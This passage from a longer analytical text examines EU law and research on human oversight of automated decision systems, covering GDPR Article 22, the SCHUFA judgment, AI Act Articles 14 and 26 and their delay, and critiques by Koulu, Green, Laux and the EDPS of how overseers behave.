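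Late in the study period, the software company began sending some pull requests through AI review and automatic approval. Whoever decides which changes may skip human review now has much of the discretion that individual reviewers once had, and one poor rule could let many bad changes through. According to He and colleagues, companies should decide in advance which changes may skip human review, set targets for the depth of review as well as for output, and keep track of which code people no longer read.

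## European law: the duty to keep a human overseer

The software company could decide which changes a person had to read, but organisations in the European Union have less choice when an automated system affects someone's rights. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, restricts decisions made without human involvement. The AI Act of 2024 also describes what a human overseer must be able to do, but its rules on oversight will not apply until December 2027 at the earliest.

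### Decisions without a person

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A bank's automatic refusal of a loan is one example. Organisations may still make such decisions if a contract requires it, if the person has explicitly agreed, or if a law authorises it and protects the person's rights. Koulu (2020) points out in *Proceduralizing control and discretion* that these broad exceptions weaken the ban considerably. A separate directive places similar restrictions on the police.

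Because the rule covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, an agency could try to avoid it by having an official approve every result with a click. In 2018 guidelines, Europe's data protection authorities said that such token involvement does not count, and that the overseer needs the authority and competence to change the decision. The Dutch grant officer of the early 1980s had the authority, but he might still not have met this standard, since he did little more than press a button.

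In December 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled out another way to avoid the law on automated decisions. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates how likely people are to repay their debts and supplies the scores to lenders. A woman who had been refused a loan asked how SCHUFA had calculated her score. SCHUFA outlined its method but kept the weights secret, and argued that the lender made the decision. The court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise SCHUFA would not have to explain the score, and the lender would usually be unable to explain it.

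After this judgment, a bank cannot avoid Article 22 merely by having a clerk at the end of the process. How the clerk uses the score also matters, and this is hard to establish from outside. Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, notes that some official guidance treats very frequent agreement with a system as a sign that the decisions are solely automated. But staff may agree often only because the system is accurate, and if regulators judged an organisation by this rate, it could protect itself by encouraging staff to reject some sound advice.

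### What the AI Act requires

The AI Act places its strictest duties on "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists high-risk uses, including some in policing, public benefits, recruitment and credit scoring. Annex I covers products such as medical devices. Software that only applies rules written by people, like the old student grant system, probably falls outside the Act, although Article 22 of the GDPR can still apply to it.

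The Act divides responsibility between the provider, which develops a system, and the deployer, which uses it. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, the provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, overseers must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly;
- remain aware of automation bias;
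- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- stop the system safely.

The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out the deployer's duties. The deployer must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them the support they need. It must also monitor the system, suspend its use if it appears to present a risk, and keep its automatically generated logs for at least six months. People affected by the decisions have a right to know that the deployer is using a high-risk system.

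These articles protect an overseer's authority better than her practical ability to use it. They set no minimum time per case, and Article 26 leaves deployers free to organise their own resources. A benefits office could train a caseworker, give her full power to override the system, and assign her 200 cases a day. A court might decide that "necessary support" includes enough time, but no court can apply the rule yet. The articles also require overseers to be competent but don't require them to practise making decisions unaided. That omission matters if the fall in detection among the Polish colonoscopy doctors was a real effect.

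Automation bias is the only cognitive bias the Act mentions. The provider has to help overseers stay aware of it, but the deployer controls many of its likely causes, such as heavy workloads and fear of blame. Awareness may also not be enough. Green cites research in which the bias persisted after people had been trained and explicitly told to verify the system's output.

For remote biometric identification, such as facial recognition in public places, Article 14 adds a stricter rule. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. How much this helps depends on how independently they judge. Suppose each checker wrongly accepts half of all false matches. A quarter of the false matches will get past both if they judge independently, but half will if the second always follows the first, the same as with one checker. Independent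 checkers will also reject more correct matches between them. If each wrongly rejects one in ten, the pair will lose 19 in 100.

EU or national law can lift this requirement for police, border, migration and asylum authorities where it considers two checks disproportionate. These authorities have the most reason to use such systems, and an exempt force could act on one officer's judgement, as the Metropolitan Police did in the London trials. Separately, when police search recorded images for a suspect, Article 26 generally requires them to get authorisation within 48 hours from a judicial authority, or an administrative authority whose binding decisions a court can review. They may not base a decision with adverse legal effects solely on the system's output.

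### A delay of at least 16 months

Articles 14 and 26 were due to apply from 2 August 2026. A few days before that date, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for the products in Annex I. The reasons given in its preamble were that technical standards were late and that member states had been slow to set up enforcement authorities.

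The missing standards are a serious problem because the Act does not define when oversight is effective. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes how hard it is to define effective oversight and to establish that overseers recognise automation bias and understand a system's limits. Some national guidance exists, including a guideline on Article 14 from the Spanish agency AESIA.

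The amendment also relaxed a general duty to train staff. Organisations that provide or use any AI system previously had to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI. They now have to help staff develop this knowledge, but need not guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level. A separate rule requires overseers of high-risk systems to be competent.

A provider that lawfully put a type of system on the market before the relevant date can keep supplying that type without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design stays the same. The 2024 Act set a final compliance deadline of August 2030 for systems intended for public authorities. Until then, an agency may find it cheaper to keep an old system than to buy a redesigned one that is easier to oversee.

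### How oversight could speed the loss of discretion

Koulu wrote before the AI Act existed, when the European Commission was already promoting human oversight as a main safeguard. She writes about courts and public administration, and begins with the history of office computers. Drawing on early studies such as Kenneth Laudon's work on American government, she argues that organisations have to centralise and standardise work before they can automate it. System designers then set the terms of each decision in advance, making choices that officials used to make.

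She cautions that officials were never free to decide as they liked, because they had to follow legislation, decrees, internal guidelines and office custom. Courts and agencies also make many routine decisions that need no discretion. Discretion matters most in cases the routine does not fit, such as that of the Dutch driver who could prove that a traffic sign had been missing. A fair estimate of how much discretion officials have lost must therefore start from the limited amount they had before.

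Lawmakers favour human oversight because it fits existing institutions, in which a judge or caseworker already signs the decision, so nobody has to redesign the procedure. It is also easy to write into a law or a software specification, and easy to prove afterwards, because the computer records that a person opened the case and pressed the button.

Koulu fears that producing this record could become the only purpose of oversight. An organisation could prove that a person took part in every decision, even if none of those people had exercised judgement. She concludes that turning decision-makers into overseers may contribute to the loss of discretion rather than limit that loss.

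She presents this as a possibility and has no data on how overseers decide. Even if empty oversight fails to protect discretion, it does not follow that it speeds its loss. That would be true only if some agencies automated work they would otherwise have left to officials, because adding an overseer made automation acceptable. Article 22 gives them a reason to do this. But Green observes that in sensitive fields such as criminal justice and child welfare, people usually made the final decision already, whatever the law required.

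Researchers could test the claim by looking at how agencies handled the same kinds of cases before a duty of oversight applied. If officials used to assess these cases in full and now only approve a computer's proposal, the duty may have helped to reduce their discretion. If a computer used to decide the cases alone, the duty has added at least some human involvement. Both changes could happen within one agency.

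### Permission to use flawed tools

Green examined 41 laws, guidance documents and other policies on human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty restricted solely automated decisions, 14 emphasised officials' discretion, and seven required human involvement to be "meaningful". None of the seven defined the word precisely, but they suggested that overseers should be able to override the system, understand how it works, avoid relying on it too much, and consider all the relevant information. Article 14 has similar aims.

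He argues that the evidence contradicts all three. American judges can override risk scores, and in several places they often did so to detain people the tool had recommended for release. They also tended to treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score. Explanations meant to help people understand a system can make them trust wrong advice more. Even people who do not simply follow a risk score may rely on the system too much, by giving risk more weight than other considerations without noticing.

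His second criticism is that trust in the overseer leads people to accept flawed tools. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court had concerns about the accuracy and fairness of COMPAS, a commercial risk score, but let judges consider it when sentencing because they kept their discretion. It upheld Eric Loomis's sentence partly on the ground that the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green objects that the score is useless if it is not allowed to change any sentence, and raises all of the court's concerns if it does change sentences. Allegheny County similarly defended its screening tool by pointing to its staff's willingness to use their own discretion.

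The overseer may also take the blame for the system's errors. After police in Detroit arrested a Black man because of a false facial recognition match, the technology companies blamed the officers, and the police chief called their investigation sloppy. The chief had also said that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time. The officers, though they had done poor work, had not chosen the system. The researcher Madeleine Elish calls people in this position "moral crumple zones" because they take blame that would otherwise damage the system's reputation.

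Green is too pessimistic about overseers' abilities. He mentions the Allegheny County study, in which screeners compensated for many wrong scores, but gives it little weight compared with experiments in which participants often lacked separate information about the case. The American judges may have been responding to incentives, since a judge is more likely to be criticized for releasing someone who then commits a crime than for detaining someone who would not have. Better incentives might therefore improve their overrides. His second criticism holds even if overseers are good at their job, because an agency can still use them to justify a system it should never have bought.

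Green would require agencies to justify an algorithm before they use it. They would first have to consider whether the use is so harmful that it should be banned outright. If not, the algorithm's role would depend on how trustworthy it is and how much discretion the decision needs:

| | Little need for discretion | Great need for discretion |
|---|---|---|
| Less trustworthy algorithm | People decide, with the algorithm's help only if research shows a benefit | People decide alone |
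| More trustworthy algorithm | The algorithm makes most or all decisions | People decide, with the algorithm's help only if research shows a benefit |

If people will work with the algorithm, the agency would have to test how they use it, first with members of the public and then with the officials who will use it. It would publish the results, and the public or an elected body would have to approve the plan. Cambridge, Massachusetts, already has a similar procedure that requires city departments to get the council's approval for surveillance technology.

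This would put responsibility on the people who choose the system. But a short experiment may not show what officials do after two years with a heavy caseload, so Green also wants agencies to keep monitoring them. Small municipalities might struggle to pay for the tests. An elected council could also approve a popular system that mainly harms a minority of residents, so its approval would not replace the right to challenge a decision in court.

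### Conditions for effective oversight

The legal scholar Johann Laux replied to such criticisms with proposals for better oversight. His article *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence* (2023) starts from the idea that institutions earn trust by preparing for the possibility that their members are biased, careless or self-interested. EDPS's *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), a report by the European Data Protection Supervisor, which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, summarises his six principles. Organisations should:

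- justify their use of the system;
- limit the terms of overseers or rotate them;
- involve several people in oversight decisions;
- give each oversight body a narrow mandate;
- allow people to challenge the arrangements in court;
- publish how the oversight works and how well it performs in tests.

Rotation makes sense for auditors, who may grow too close to the organisation they inspect. It would be riskier for frontline overseers, because a caseworker who moves on every two years takes her local knowledge with her. Laux does not claim that his principles would make AI systems risk-free.

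The EDPS adopts four conditions from Sterz and colleagues (2024). Overseers need a way to intervene, enough information to judge the output, real freedom to override it, and intentions that suit the role. The EDPS's example shows how much the last condition depends on management. From 2016 to 2019, Australia's Robodebt scheme compared welfare recipients' reported income with tax data and sent out debt notices when the two did not match. Staff were supposed to review the notices, but many approved them without a proper check, partly because their targets were based on the number of notices rather than their accuracy.

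Polish job counsellors rarely changed the computer's profiles. According to the EDPS, some local managers discouraged or even prohibited changes because they feared scrutiny from higher authorities. The low override rate may therefore partly reflect pressure from managers rather than trust in the computer.

The report recommends giving overseers enough time, protecting them from reprisals, and training them on real examples of the system's failures. It also describes a way to keep them alert that security checkpoints already use. Software inserts fake images of weapons into X-rays of luggage and immediately shows the screener whether she caught each one. Test alerts could work in much the same way to show how well London officers check facial recognition matches.

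The EDPS agrees with Green that an overseer cannot make up for a fundamentally flawed system, and it supports public evaluation of systems before organisations use them. Its evidence is not always reliable, since it too attributes VioGén's 95 per cent agreement rate to the Eticas audit. The report also does not interpret the law, so organisations can ignore its recommendations unless regulators or the delayed standards adopt them.

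### How overseers behave in experiments

Automation bias is the danger the AI Act names, but experiments suggest it is not the only one. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports three experiments in the Netherlands, two with citizens (605 and 904 participants) and one with 1,345 civil servants. Participants made decisions about teachers' contracts. Some received a prediction from an algorithm and others an equivalent one from a human expert, along with information that gave them reason to doubt it.

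Participants in all three experiments were no more likely to follow the algorithm than to follow the expert. This is evidence against a special deference to computers, but it does not show that people checked the advice well, because they could have relied too much on both sources.

The second experiment also tested selective adherence, or following advice only when one already agrees with it. Citizens were more likely to follow a negative prediction when the teacher was from an ethnic minority, in line with a common stereotype, whether the prediction came from the algorithm or the expert. The civil servants did not show this pattern. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc think the then-recent Dutch childcare benefits scandal had made the civil servants more alert to discrimination. If so, that alertness may fade. The civil servants may also have been more careful in an experiment than they would be at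 work.

An agency could easily overlook selective adherence. Suppose a system wrongly flags 20 people from the majority and 20 from a minority for fraud. One overseer corrects 10 mistakes in each group, while another corrects 15 in the majority group and 5 in the minority group. Both make 20 overrides, so only a comparison between the groups would reveal the second overseer's bias. Making her aware of automation bias would not necessarily help, because she already disagrees with the system often.

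The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's research service, studied whether human overseers prevent discrimination. For *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), Gaudeul and colleagues ran experiments on hiring and lending with 1,400 professionals. Some received no recommendations, while others received them from an AI system that was designed to be fair or from one that was not. According to the EDPS, the professionals were no more inclined to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones. They also tended to put the company's interests ahead of fairness.

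If overseers follow both systems equally, a job applicant's chances depend heavily on which one the employer bought. This supports Green's emphasis on the choice of system and is a problem for EDPS recommendations that rely on the organisation's goodwill. The report acknowledges that Laux's principles may not work where an organisation's norms are biased.

The EDPS describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists assessed 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI system. When the suggestions were wrong, accuracy fell significantly, even among experienced radiologists. This does not contradict the Dutch results, because the radiology experiment compared decisions made with good and bad advice, whereas Alon-Barkat and Busuioc compared advice from a machine with advice from a person.

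### When oversight becomes a form

Organisations will have to convince regulators that their overseers do what the Act requires. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, written for small and medium-sized firms before the delay, warned that these firms would need evidence of how they use and monitor each system, keep logs, and pass on problems. The easiest way to produce this evidence is to have the overseer fill in a form.

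Suppose a benefits caseworker has to tick three boxes before closing a case, to confirm that she has read the system's output, is aware of automation bias, and has considered other information. With 60 cases a day, she will soon tick them without thinking, but the regulator will find a complete file for every case. Oversight will then have become codified work itself, much like that of the Canadian police officers who filled in forms for insurers and licensing authorities. The caseworker may even have less time to look at each case than before the form existed.

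The logs required by Article 26 have a similar weakness. Depending on the system, they may record when the overseer opened a case, how long it stayed on her screen and whether she changed the result, but they cannot show whether she was at her desk or what she was thinking about.

Some records do improve judgement. The Dutch police's stalking checklist might have made an officer take the threat to Linda van der Giesen more seriously, because its questions were about her situation. A benefits form could likewise ask whether the claimant's income has changed since the system received its data. Unlike a box about the caseworker's awareness of automation bias, this question would require her to look at the file, and someone else could check her answer.

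Written reasons can also help if they refer to the particular case. Koulu explains that a judge's reasons show the parties that the court has considered what they said, which a general clause cannot do. But some organisations require reasons, or a supervisor's approval, only for overrides. An overseer short of time can then avoid the extra work by agreeing with the system. Asking overseers for a short reason in a random sample of cases, whether or not they agreed with the system, would remove that incentive without adding work to every case.

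The EDPS wants standard measures of how well oversight works, and the choice of measure will affect how overseers behave. Staff can raise the number of overrides by rejecting a few results at random, and can inflate review time by leaving cases open on the screen. The share of planted errors that overseers catch is harder to fake, but it covers only the kinds of error that someone thought to plant.
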